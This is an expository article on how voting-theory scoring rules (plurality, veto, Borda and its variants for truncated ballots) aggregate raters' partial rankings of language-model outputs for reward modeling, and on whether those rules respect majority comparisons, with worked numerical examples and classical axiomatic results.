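# Scoring rules for partial rankings of model outputs, and whether they respect majority comparisons

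## Incomplete rankings, points and majority comparisons

Developers train language models partly on human judgments. A model produces several outputs for the same prompt, raters (also called labelers or annotators) compare them, and the developer uses the comparisons to make the preferred kind of output more likely. Raters often disagree and rarely compare all the outputs, so someone has to choose a method for turning partial and conflicting rankings into one score per output.

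Researchers in voting theory, or social choice theory, have studied the same problem for elections since the eighteenth century. A rater's ranking is a ballot, the outputs are the candidates, and the scoring method is a voting rule. The theory is useful because a method can look reasonable and still give the highest score to an output that loses a majority comparison against every other output. Whether this can happen depends on how the method awards points and, when ballots are incomplete, on how it treats the outputs a rater left out.

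### From rankings to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors labeled the data. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. OpenAI chose this format to collect comparisons faster. It then used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to take a prompt and an output and return a single number, the output's score. For each pair, training raises the score of the higher-ranked output relative to that of the lower-ranked one. Finally, OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT by reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, so that high-scoring outputs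 became more likely.

The reward model must also score outputs that no rater has seen, since a language model can produce effectively unlimited outputs. This would be an ordinary estimation problem if raters broadly agreed, but the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, after a screening test that selected partly for agreement with the researchers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when raters genuinely disagree, fitting a single reward aggregates their preferences, and the training objective then settles trade-offs between people in a way that no one chose.

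A majority at a single prompt exists only if several people judge the same outputs, and in most preference data they don't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares its own dataset, Community Alignment, with two widely used ones, HH and PRISM. HH and PRISM have one rater per prompt, while Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts that at least ten raters judged. A reward model trained on HH or PRISM pools raters across different prompts, and nobody can check directly whether a majority prefers its highest-scoring output at a given prompt.

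### Three kinds of incomplete ranking

Suppose a model has produced four outputs, W, X, Y and Z, which form six pairs. A complete ranking orders the two outputs in every pair. A ranking can be incomplete in three ways.

| Kind | Example | Pairs ordered | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-truncated ranking | The rater puts W first and X second and stops; Y and Z both go below | 5 | Y against Z |
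| Slate ranking | The rater sees only W, X and Y, and ranks them W > X > Y | 3 | Everything about Z |
| Declared tie | The rater sees all four and reports W > X = Y > Z | 5 | Nothing; the rater has judged X and Y equal |

A single favourite is the shortest top-truncated ranking. Each Community Alignment rater picked one preferred output out of four, which orders three of the six pairs. In the Indonesian dataset *IndoPref* (2025), raters saw five outputs per prompt and selected the one they liked best overall, which orders four of the ten pairs. The developers later converted the annotations to pairs. The raters also graded every output for relevance and fluency, so the dataset contains some information about the other four outputs that the ranking lacks.

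Slate rankings are common for a different reason. An InstructGPT labeler who ranked six outputs produced a complete ranking of those six, but a slate ranking of all the outputs the model might have given. This causes no problem if all raters of a prompt see the same six. If different raters see different subsets, an output's total score depends on how often it was shown as well as how much raters liked it.

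The InstructGPT interface encouraged labelers to declare a tie when two outputs seemed of similar quality, and the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training the reward model. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an alternative from Nakano and colleagues, who kept tied pairs and averaged the two directions, which is like giving each output half a vote. Suppose three raters prefer X to Y, one prefers Y to X, and six call it a tie. X leads by two votes under either method, but its share of the vote is 75% if ties are dropped and 60% if they are split. Dropping ties therefore doesn't change which output wins, but it makes the raters look more decided than they were.

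Unranked outputs are hard to interpret. In *The Borda Class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss define top-truncated ballots so that every unranked candidate is worse than every ranked one, reasoning that a voter with too many options saves effort by leaving out those she likes least. They allow two readings of how the unranked candidates compare with each other. Either the voter is indifferent between them, or she never compared them. In a slate ranking, we can't even assume that unranked outputs are worse than ranked ones. The rater never saw Z, so treating it as worse than W would penalize it just for not being shown.

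"Unranked" can mean worse, equal or unseen, and often the data file does not record which. The interface is usually the best clue. A rater who could have ranked all four outputs but stopped after two gives some information about the other two. If the screen accepted only one choice, the rater may have firm views on the other three that they could not record, and assuming indifference among those three is little more than a convenience. A looser ballot format avoids part of the problem. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) studies ballots that are strict partial orders, in which any pair may be left unordered.

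### Points for positions

Start with complete rankings of m outputs. A positional scoring rule gives each output a number of points that depends only on its position on each ballot, adds the points up over all ballots, and picks the output with the highest total (or several outputs, if they tie). The list of points for first place, second place and so on is the score vector. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) lists the standard ones:

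- plurality, (1, 0, ..., 0), which counts first places only;
- veto, (1, ..., 1, 0), which in effect counts last places against an output;
- k-approval, with one point for each of the top k positions and none below;
- the Borda rule, (m−1, m−2, ..., 0), in which the points fall by equal steps.

Adding the same constant to every entry, or multiplying every entry by the same positive number, does not change the winner, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between entries matter.

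Now take ten raters who have ranked three outputs to the same prompt.

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 4 | B > C > A |

With three outputs, the Borda vector is (2, 1, 0). A gets two points from each of six raters and none from the other four, for a total of 12. B gets 2 × 4 points for its first places and 1 × 5 for its second places, for a total of 13. C has five second places and no first places, so it gets 5.

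| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 4 | 0 | A |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | 12 | 13 | 5 | B |
| Veto (1, 1, 0) | 6 | 9 | 5 | B |

The winner therefore depends on how many points second place earns. If first place earns 1 point, second place s and last place 0, then A has 6 points, B has 4 + 5s and C has 5s. B beats A when s exceeds 0.4, so B wins under Borda, which has s = 0.5 on this scale.

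### Majority comparisons

The same ballots can also be read pair by pair. The pairwise margin of x over y is the number of ballots that place x above y minus the number that place y above x. In the example, six raters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A, so A has a margin of +2 over B. A also beats C by 6 to 4, and B beats C by 9 to 1, a margin of +8.

An output with a positive margin against every other output is the Condorcet winner, and one with a negative margin against every other output is the Condorcet loser. Here A is the Condorcet winner and C is the Condorcet loser. There can be at most one of each, and there may be neither. If three raters submit A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner or loser.

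A rule has Condorcet consistency if it always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, and Condorcet-loser consistency if it never picks a Condorcet loser. The second property is weaker in the sense that it rules out only one output, but a rule can have the first without the second. For example, the minimax rule, which picks the output whose worst defeat is smallest, has Condorcet consistency. But with nine raters, three outputs can beat each other 6 to 3 in a cycle while a fourth loses to each of them 5 to 4. Minimax then picks the fourth, which is the Condorcet loser.

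In the ten-rater example Borda picks B although A is the Condorcet winner, so Borda is not Condorcet-consistent. It does have the weaker property, and *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) restates the classical theorem that no other positional scoring rule has it. Plurality, for example, fails. Suppose four raters rank X > Y > Z, three rank Y > Z > X and two rank Z > Y > X. Plurality picks X, which has four first places, although X loses to both Y and Z by 5 to 4.

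On a complete ballot, an output's Borda points equal the number of outputs ranked below it, so its total is the number of pairwise votes it wins over all ballots. A wins 6 votes against B and 6 against C, for a total of 12. B wins 4 against A and 9 against C, for 13, and C wins 4 against A and 1 against B, for 5. Terzopoulou and Endriss note that ranking the outputs by the sum of their pairwise margins gives the same order. Here the sums are +4 for A, +6 for B and −10 for C. B wins because Borda counts the size of its majority over C, whereas a majority rule counts only that B beat C.

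### Counting ballots that leave a pair open

Pairwise margins can be computed from incomplete rankings without any new decision about how to assign points. A ballot that does not order x and y counts for neither of them, whether the rater was indifferent, never compared the two, or never saw one of them. The definitions of the Condorcet winner and loser stay the same.

Suppose the ten raters had been able to mark only their favourite. Six would have marked A and four B. A still beats B by 6 to 4. A beats C by 6 to 0, because the four raters who marked B left A and C unordered, and B beats C by 4 to 0. A is still the Condorcet winner and C the Condorcet loser, but B's margin over C has shrunk from 8 to 4.

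A stricter convention says that x beats y only if more than half of all raters place x above y. Terzopoulou and Endriss use wording of this kind when they describe a rule that counts how many rivals a candidate beats "by a strict majority of agents". The two conventions agree on complete ballots but differ on the favourites-only ballots. Only four of the ten raters placed B above C, so under the stricter convention B no longer beats C, and C is no longer a Condorcet loser, even though no rater placed it above anything.

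The stricter version has some merit, since a 2-to-1 result among ten raters is weak evidence of what all ten would prefer. But it treats raters who did not order a pair of outputs as if they had judged the two equal, which is hard to defend with slate rankings. If each rater sees four outputs out of twenty, hardly any pair will have been ordered by half the raters, so there will be almost no Condorcet winners or losers. The margin convention is more practical, although some of its majorities rest on very few ballots.

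Borda is more sensitive to truncation. If people name only their favourites, each ballot gives two points to the named output and t points to each of the two unranked ones. A then has 12 + 4t points and B has 8 + 6t, so A wins whenever t is below 2, meaning an unranked output gets less than a first-placed one. With complete rankings, the same ten people with the same opinions would have chosen B under Borda. The shorter ballots omit the fact that five of A's six supporters ranked B second.

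### A or B?

Six of the ten raters put A first, so six would object if a developer proposed to replace A with B or C. B's advantage also depends on C being in the set. Without C, every sensible rule picks A over B, by 6 to 4. C is nobody's first choice and loses to both A and B in majority comparisons. It may be in the set only because the model happened to generate it, and it is hard to see why its presence should decide between the other two.

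The case for B is that only one rater puts it last, while four put A last, and that its average position is 1.7 against A's 1.8. If those four raters find A offensive or useless, then B is the output that nearly everyone can accept. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the stronger support of a narrower majority, and they also report the standing complaint that this rewards bland answers. However, a ranking does not record how much anyone minds an output. The four raters who put A last may think all three outputs are fine. Their ballots show only that they placed C between B and A, which indicates strong feeling only if C is a meaningful yardstick.

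People disagree partly because they make different assumptions about what the raters are doing. If there is one best output and raters make mistakes in spotting it, the choice between A and B depends on the pattern of mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in reward modeling, ranks B above A in the idealized case where every pair is equally represented and each output can have its own reward. If the raters want different things, there is no right answer to estimate, and somebody has to decide whether being ranked first by six people outweighs being ranked last by four.

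The example is more divided than typical rating data. Two randomly chosen raters agree on a randomly chosen pair of outputs about 58% of the time, well below the figure for the InstructGPT labelers. The Borda totals and the majority comparison between A and B are also close. If one of the four raters who said B > C > A had said B > A > C instead, A and B would have tied Borda totals of 13. If one of the five who said A > B > C had put B first, the majority comparison would be tied at five votes each.

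## What scoring rules can and cannot guarantee on complete rankings

A developer can decide in advance what requirements a rule must meet on any set of ballots and see which rules meet them, instead of arguing over A and B case by case. Voting theorists call such requirements axioms. We assume for now that every rater ranks all m outputs.

### Four axioms for scoring rules

Four axioms together single out the positional scoring rules.

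- Anonymity: only the ballots count, and not who submitted them. An expert's ranking has the same weight as a novice's.
- Neutrality: if every rater swaps X and Y on the ballot, X and Y swap places in the result. The rule can't favour the output on the left of the screen, or the one from the newer model.
- Reinforcement: split the raters into two groups. If some outputs win in both groups, exactly those outputs win when the groups pool their ballots.
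- Continuity: if X is the sole winner in one group, then enough copies of that group will outvote any other group.

*Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (Smith, 1973) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be a "point system", and H. Peyton Young published a shorter proof a year later. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) presents Young's theorem in two steps. First, only scoring rules and chains of scoring rules, in which a second score vector breaks ties under the first, satisfy anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement. Adding continuity then rules out the chains.

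The problem with a chain is that one ballot can overturn the result of two million others. Suppose a developer counts first places and uses second places only to break ties. One rater ranks A > B > C and another ranks B > C > A. A and B have one first place each, and B wins on second places. B still wins with a million copies of this pair. But if one more rater ranks A > B > C, A wins by a single first place.

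Young's proof also shows where the points come from. For two outputs, X and Y, it counts how many more ballots put X than Y in each position. If all these differences are zero, the first three axioms force a tie, so the result depends only on the differences. Each list of differences can be plotted in space. If X beats Y in two groups of ballots, reinforcement means X also beats Y when the groups are pooled, so the lists for which X wins form a convex region. The lists for which Y wins form another, and a flat boundary separates the two. The boundary's equation sets a weighted sum of the differences to zero, and the weights are the points for each position.

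The four axioms don't require a higher place to earn more points. A rule that picks the output with the most second places satisfies all of them. To exclude it, we need something like monotonicity, which requires that a winner still win after a rater moves it up. If a lower place never earns more points than a higher one, the rule satisfies both monotonicity and participation, which means that a rater never gets a worse result by submitting a sincere ballot than by abstaining. *Scoring rules and social choice properties*, by Llamazares and Peña, lists both among the properties that all such rules share, though participation holds only if ties are broken in a fixed order.

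Reinforcement is easy to accept when the two groups are batches of similar raters. Anonymity is less obvious because a developer may have good reason to trust some raters more than others.

### Cancellation and the Borda rule

Borda is the only rule that satisfies Young's four axioms for it, also from 1974. These keep neutrality and reinforcement and add faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness requires that if there is only one rater, her top output wins. Cancellation requires that all outputs win if, for every pair of outputs X and Y, as many raters rank X over Y as Y over X.

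Two raters are enough to show how restrictive cancellation is. If one submits A > B > C and the other submits C > B > A, every pair is tied at 1 to 1, so cancellation requires all three outputs to win. With points (1, s, 0), A and C get 1 point each and B gets 2s, so all three win only if s = 0.5, which is Borda. Cancellation therefore excludes scoring rules that favor B because neither rater puts it last, as well as those that penalize B because neither puts it first.

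With four outputs, a ballot and its reverse are no longer enough to distinguish Borda from every other scoring rule. The vector (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0), for example, also gives every output the same total from any such pair. The two rules differ on the ballots A > B > C > D, D > C > A > B, D > B > A > C and C > B > A > D. Each pair of outputs is tied 2 to 2, and Borda gives every output 6 points, but (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0) gives B 2.7 points, C and D 2 each, and A 1.3.

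Cancellation and reinforcement together make the result depend only on the pairwise margins. Suppose two groups of raters, P and Q, have the same margins, and let R be a group whose ballots are Q's ballots reversed. Q and R together tie on every pair, so adding them to P leaves P's winners unchanged. P and R together also tie on every pair, so adding them to Q leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions give the same pool of ballots, so P and Q have the same winners. Young could leave out anonymity because no margin changes when two raters swap ballots.

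Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, replace faithfulness with monotonicity and drop the assumption that each rater's comparisons are transitive. Their characterization therefore covers a rater who judges every pair separately and reports X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

### Condorcet's 81 voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, objected that every scoring rule can fail to choose an output that beats each of the others by majority, and gave an example with 81 voters.

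| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A > B > C |
| 1 | A > C > B |
| 29 | B > A > C |
| 10 | B > C > A |
| 10 | C > A > B |
| 1 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose first, second and third place earn 1, s and 0 points. A scores 31 + 39s from 31 first places and 39 second places, and B scores 39 + 31s from 39 first places and 31 second places. B therefore leads A by 8(1 − s), which is positive for every s below 1.

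At s = 1, the veto rule, A and B tie at 70. Terzopoulou's lecture slides, *Axiomatic Social Choice*, give a seven-voter profile that covers this case. Three voters rank A > B > C, two rank B > C > A, one ranks B > A > C and one ranks C > A > B. A beats each rival by 4 to 3 but gets 3 + 2s points to B's 3 + 3s, so B leads for every s above 0, including s = 1.

If we pool the two examples, A is still the Condorcet winner on the 88 ballots, with 45 votes to 43 against B, but B now leads A by 8 − 7s points. That lead is at least 1 for every s from 0 to 1, and C is far behind, so B wins under every scoring rule. Fishburn (1974) identified this kind of case in *Paradoxes of voting*, where a Condorcet winner loses to the same rival under every rule with strictly decreasing points. Llamazares and Peña credit Fishburn and Donald Saari with the general theorem that no scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent.

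### Why Borda never picks a Condorcet loser

Let n be the number of raters and W(x, y) the number of ballots that place x above y. On complete ballots W(x, y) + W(y, x) = n, so the pairwise margin of x over y is 2W(x, y) − n. Since an output's Borda total is the number of pairwise votes it wins against its m − 1 rivals,

Borda total of x = ½ × [n(m − 1) + the sum of x's pairwise margins].

The margin of x over y is the negative of the margin of y over x, so the margin sums of all the outputs add up to zero. The average Borda total is therefore n(m − 1)/2 for any set of ballots.

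A Condorcet loser has a negative margin against every rival, so its Borda total is below the average. Some other output must then be above the average, so the Condorcet loser can't win. By the same argument, a Condorcet winner is always above the average. In Condorcet's example, the margin sums are +40 for A, +56 for B and −96 for C. The Borda totals are 101, 109 and 33, with an average of 81.

A Condorcet winner never finishes last under Borda, which is why methods that repeatedly eliminate below-average outputs never eliminate it. But Merlin notes that a Condorcet winner can finish next to last and a Condorcet loser can finish second. Suppose A beats B, C and D by one vote each, B beats C by one vote, and B and C each beat D by 21. The margin sums are +3 for A, +21 for B, +19 for C and −43 for D, so A finishes third of four.

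A developer who wants a set of acceptable outputs can approve every output with an above-average Borda score. Brandl and Peters (2018) study this rule in *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule*. It always approves a Condorcet winner and never approves a Condorcet loser. Their axioms for it include neutrality, reinforcement and faithfulness, as do Young's axioms for Borda.

### Every other scoring rule can pick one

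Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) proved in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* that Borda's rule is the only scoring rule that never picks a Condorcet loser. Borda had already given an example with 21 voters in which plurality does pick one. Eight voters rank A > B > C, seven rank B > C > A and six rank C > B > A. Plurality picks A, although A loses to both B and C by 13 to 8. Under Borda's rule, B wins with 28 points, while C gets 19 and A gets 16.

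These 21 ballots are a counterexample only to rules very close to plurality. With points (1, s, 0), A has 8 and B has 7 + 14s, so B overtakes A when s exceeds 1/14. For larger s we need other ballots, and two constructions are enough for three outputs.

For s below 0.5, *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* uses b + 1 voters who rank A > C > B, b who rank B > C > A and two who rank C > B > A. A loses to B and to C by one vote each, but wins on points once b exceeds (1 + s)/(1 − 2s). At s = 0.4, b = 8 is enough. With those 19 voters, A scores 9 points, and B and C score 8.8 each. At s = 0.499, the same construction needs 1,503 voters.

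For s above 0.5, Terzopoulou's slides give an example with k voters who rank A > B > C, k who rank C > B > A and one who ranks A > C > B. B loses to each rival by one vote but wins on points once k exceeds 1/(2s − 1). Under veto, five voters are enough, with B getting 4 points and A and C getting 3 each.

When second place earns less than half a point, the rule scores too highly a divisive output that almost half the raters put first and the rest put last. Above half a point, it gives too high a score to an output that most raters put in the middle, even if majorities prefer each alternative to it.

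Llamazares and Peña consider when a scoring rule can pick an "absolute loser", an output that more than half the voters rank last. If first place earns 1 point and last place 0, a rule is guaranteed not to pick an absolute loser if and only if its points for all m positions add up to at least m/2. Borda's points add up to exactly m/2, so it meets this condition. Veto's add up to m − 1, so it does too, although it can still pick a Condorcet loser that few voters rank last. Plurality's add up to only 1, so it can pick an absolute loser when there are three or more outputs. In Borda's example, 13 of the 21 voters rank the plurality winner last.

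According to a theorem of Dominique Lepelley that Merlin reports, plurality is the only scoring rule that always picks an output that more than half the raters put first. Borda failed to do this in the ten-rater example. So with three or more outputs, no scoring rule both always picks a majority favourite when there is one and never picks a Condorcet loser.

### Rare failures and dominance

Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated how often a scoring rule picks the Condorcet loser when there is one. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* reprints their figures for three alternatives and 101 voters, including these:

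| Points for second place | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 |
| 1 (veto) | 0.045 |

The rule with s = 0.4 picks a Condorcet loser on some ballot sets where plurality does not. This follows from the paper's main theorem, which says that one rule dominates another if the ballot sets on which it picks a Condorcet loser are a proper subset of those on which the other does. Borda dominates every other scoring rule because it never picks a Condorcet loser. With three or more alternatives, no other scoring rule dominates any scoring rule, however close to Borda it is.

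For s = 0.4 and plurality, two sets of ballots are enough to check the claim. On Borda's 21 ballots, plurality picks the Condorcet loser A, while s = 0.4 gives B 12.6 points against A's 8. The paper's recipe for the opposite case gives 37 ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 15 | A > C > B |
| 3 | B > A > C |
| 13 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |
| 3 | C > B > A |

A loses its majority comparisons with B and C, each by 19 to 18. Plurality picks B, which has 16 first places to A's 15 and C's 6. If first place earns 1 point, second place s = 0.4 and third place 0, A wins with 17.4 points to 17.2 each for B and C.

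The probabilities are compatible with the theorem because they measure how large a rule's set of bad cases is, under some assumption about which ballots are likely, while dominance requires one rule's set to lie entirely inside another's. A small set can still contain cases that a larger one lacks. The set for s = 0.4 is small because the rule differs from Borda by only a tenth of a point per second place. A Condorcet loser always trails some output under Borda, so a bad case occurs only if these small differences make up the whole deficit. That happens only when the Borda totals are close or the numbers of second places differ greatly.

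A developer who scores thousands of prompts should probably care more about how often a rule fails than about whether another rule would have avoided a particular failure. By that standard, s = 0.4 is much better than plurality, even though neither rule dominates the other. But the failure probabilities depend on an assumed distribution of ballots, and the ballots for a given kind of prompt may be distributed differently.

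The absence of dominance also depends on allowing every combination of rankings. *Scoring Rules and Preference Restrictions* (Kamwa and Valognes, 2017) examines three-candidate elections in which some rankings never occur.

| Restriction | Rules that can pick a Condorcet loser |
|---|---|
| Some candidate is never last | s below 0.5 |
| Some candidate is never first | s above 0.5 |
| Some candidate is never in the middle | every s except 0.5 |

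If one of three outputs is a safe answer that no rater puts last, veto never picks a Condorcet loser. Plurality can, and under the assumed distribution it does so in about 1.9% of cases with nine voters and 2.8% with very many, so veto dominates plurality on such ballots. Borda never picks a Condorcet loser under any of the three restrictions, which matters if nobody knows in advance which one holds.

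### What the two sides reply to each other

Condorcet's 81-voter example still shows the disagreement most clearly. As with the ten raters, the case for A is that a majority prefers it to B, and B wins only because C is on the ballot.

Donald Saari, a mathematician and one of Borda's main modern defenders, argues that some of these ballots should cancel out. Three raters who say A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B put each output once in each position, so their ballots give no reason to prefer any of the three. The 81 ballots contain ten such triples, and one that runs the other way: A > C > B, C > B > A and B > A > C. Removing these 33 ballots leaves 20 raters who say A > B > C and 28 who say B > A > C, so B now wins under a majority vote too. On this view, A's one-vote majority comes from ballots that should have had no effect.

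The argument needs only axioms that most people accept. Any anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie on each triple. A Condorcet-consistent rule must pick B on the remaining 48 ballots. Reinforcement then requires B to win on all 81 ballots, but Condorcet consistency requires A to win on them. So with three outputs, no anonymous and neutral rule that picks winners can satisfy both reinforcement and Condorcet consistency. If such a rule always picks the Condorcet winner, adding a perfectly tied group of raters can change the result.

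Defenders of majority rule can answer that the triples are tied only when all three outputs are compared together. Between A and B, 21 of the 33 raters in the triples prefer A and 12 prefer B. Cancelling their ballots discards this majority for A because of how the same raters rank C.

Borda's defenders reply that the position of C is information too. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin argues that forbidding third alternatives any influence on a comparison is too strict, since this prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. He relaxes the condition only enough to allow that response, and shows that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the relaxed condition along with several other standard axioms. As with the ten raters, this is convincing only if the outputs ranked between two others are a meaningful measure of how strongly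 a rater prefers one to the other.

Saari has another reply to the charge that C decides the outcome. Every scoring rule can reverse its ranking of two outputs when others are removed, but he proved, as Merlin reports, that Borda allows the fewest such inconsistencies. *The Borda Method Is Most Likely to Respect the Condorcet Principle* (Van Newenhizen, 1992) shows that if all combinations of ballots are equally likely, or nearly so, Borda maximizes the chance that the group's ranking of two candidates agrees with the majority between them. Both results favour Borda over other scoring rules, but neither is an argument against using majority comparisons directly.

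Such a person can also keep a form of reinforcement by asking for a whole ranking instead of just a winner. Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the ballots on the most pairwise judgments. It puts a Condorcet winner first, and if two groups share a best ranking, that ranking is also best for the pooled ballots. On the 81 ballots it gives A > B > C. Saari's argument does not apply to Kemeny's rule, because under that rule a triple such as A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B does not produce a tie among all six rankings. Those three rankings each agree with the triple on five pairwise judgments, and the other three agree on only four. The 48 remaining voters favour B > A > C, which is not among the triple's best rankings, so the two groups share no best ranking and reinforcement does not apply.

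## How many points an unranked output should get

If a rater ranks only the best k of m outputs and leaves the others unordered below them, the ranked outputs can keep their usual Borda points of m−1, m−2 and so on. How many points the remaining m−k outputs should get is an open question, and voting theorists have proposed several answers.

| Rule | Ranked outputs, from the top | Each unranked output |
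|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic Borda | m−1, m−2, ..., m−k | 0 |
| Averaged Borda | m−1, m−2, ..., m−k | (m−k−1)/2 |
| Optimistic Borda | m−1, m−2, ..., m−k | m−k−1 |
| Modified Borda | k, k−1, ..., 1 | 0 |

Pessimistic Borda scores every unranked output as if the rater had put it last. Optimistic Borda scores each as if it held the next free position, and averaged Borda gives each the mean of the remaining points.

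Modified Borda always picks the same winners as the optimistic rule, even though it gives a ballot's first choice more points when the ballot is longer. Subtracting m−k−1 from every entry of a ballot's optimistic vector gives the modified one, so every output loses the same number of points from that ballot.

According to Kamwa (2021, *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect...*), Kiribati and Slovenia use pessimistic Borda in political elections, while the Irish Green Party counts truncated ballots optimistically when it elects its leader.

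### Three ballots, three results

Terzopoulou and Endriss give an example with four outputs in which the treatment of unranked outputs decides the winner. The first rater submits A > B > {C, D}, where braces mark the unranked outputs. The second submits B > {A, C, D}, and the third submits the complete ranking C > D > A > B. The sums below list the points from the three ballots in that order.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
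|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | B |
| Averaged | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 | 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 3.5 | A and B |
| Optimistic | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | A and C |
| Modified | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | A and C |

All three raters ranked B, so it gets 5 points under pessimistic, averaged and optimistic Borda. The result changes mainly because the second rater ranked only B. That ballot puts B three points ahead of every rival under pessimistic Borda, but only one point ahead under optimistic Borda.

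### Half a point for a tie

We can also calculate the points by comparing pairs of outputs on each ballot. An output in position j has m−j outputs below it and no ties. An unranked output has nothing below it and is tied with the other m−k−1 unranked outputs. If an output gets one point for each output below it and t points for each tie, then t = 0 gives pessimistic Borda, t = 0.5 gives averaged Borda and t = 1 gives optimistic Borda.

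At t = 0.5, each ballot contributes one point per pair of outputs, whether or not the rater ordered the pair. An output's points from a ballot are then half of [m−1, plus the number of outputs below it, minus the number above it]. Over n ballots, its total is half of [n(m−1) plus the sum of its pairwise margins], which is the same formula as for Borda on complete ballots. In the example, the margins of A, B, C and D sum to +1, +1, 0 and −2. Adding 9 to each and halving gives 5, 5, 4.5 and 3.5 points.

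Averaged Borda needs only the pairwise margins. The other rules also need the number of raters who left each pair open, because pessimistic Borda counts an open pair as a loss for both outputs and optimistic Borda counts it as a win for both.

A scoring rule defined in words can hide the choice of how many points an unranked output gets. Suppose a developer gives output x one point for every output it is "at least as good as". Terzopoulou and Endriss show that this rule is optimistic Borda if leaving outputs unranked means they are equally good, but pessimistic Borda if it means the rater never compared them. Averaged Borda is the same under both readings.

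The half-point method also works on ballots that are not top-truncated. *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots* (Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett, 2014) extends Borda to ballots that may leave any pair unordered, and its rule agrees with averaged Borda on top-truncated ballots. If a rater of four outputs says only that A is better than B and C is better than D, then A and C each get one point for the output they beat and half a point for each of the two outputs they weren't compared with, for a total of 2. B and D each get only the two half points, for a total of 1.

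The number of points given for a tie can decide a real election. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) describes a 2022 race for the Alaska House of Representatives with three candidates. Sarah Vance had 4,960 of 9,519 first-place votes, but 3,907 of her supporters ranked nobody else. With no points for a tie, Vance beats her main rival, Louis Flora, by 1,007 points. With half a point, as in averaged Borda, Flora wins by 92.5, and with a full point, by 1,192. Their scores are equal when a tie is worth about 0.46 points.

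### The Borda class

So far we have assumed that ranked outputs keep their Borda points. Terzopoulou and Endriss derive this from axioms. They start with anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity, which characterize scoring rules on complete ballots. These four axioms also characterize scoring rules on top-truncated ballots, but they allow a different score vector for each ballot length and don't constrain how the vectors relate. A developer could double the points on every complete ballot, for example, because anonymity only requires identical ballots to count equally.

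Reinforcement again excludes majority methods. One such method picks the output that beats the most rivals by a strict majority of raters. Suppose three raters submit A > B > D > {C, E}, C > A > B > {D, E} and B > C > A > {D, E}. A, B and C tie with three majority wins each. A fourth rater submits A > B > C > D > E, which on its own makes A the only winner. Reinforcement requires A to win alone when all four ballots are counted together, but A and B still have three majority wins each, so they tie.

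Monotonicity is one of two more axioms that connect the score vectors. It requires that if B is among the winners and some rater placed A above B, swapping A and B on that ballot makes B the sole winner. A scoring rule satisfies this exactly when every output gets more points than anything the rater placed below it. This rules out plurality, which ignores the order below first place. It also rules out giving unranked outputs the same points as the last ranked one, which Terzopoulou and Endriss had proposed earlier for ballots on which "unranked" doesn't mean "worse". Monotonicity is reasonable only if raters placed the unranked outputs below the ranked ones.

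Top-cancellation applies when all raters put the same set of outputs at the top of their ballots, each in a strict order. If every pair within this set is tied, either all the outputs in the set win or none does. For example, one rater submits A > B > {C, D} and another submits B > A > C > D. Both put A and B at the top, and A and B are tied. C and D cannot win because both raters placed them lower, so A and B must both win with equal totals. On complete ballots the axioms already imply Borda, so the second rater gives B 3 points and A 2. The first must therefore give A exactly one point more than B.

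The same argument with k ranked outputs, and a complete ballot that reverses them, fixes every step between ranked outputs at one point. Adding a constant to all the points on a ballot changes nothing, so we can let first place earn m−1 on every ballot. This leaves the score vectors

(m−1, m−2, ..., m−k, s, ..., s), where s is below m−k and may depend on k.

Terzopoulou and Endriss call the rules with these vectors the Borda class. Pessimistic, averaged and optimistic Borda all belong to it and differ only in s. The class also allows negative values of s, but Terzopoulou and Endriss suggest that a value between 0 and m−k−1 is more reasonable.

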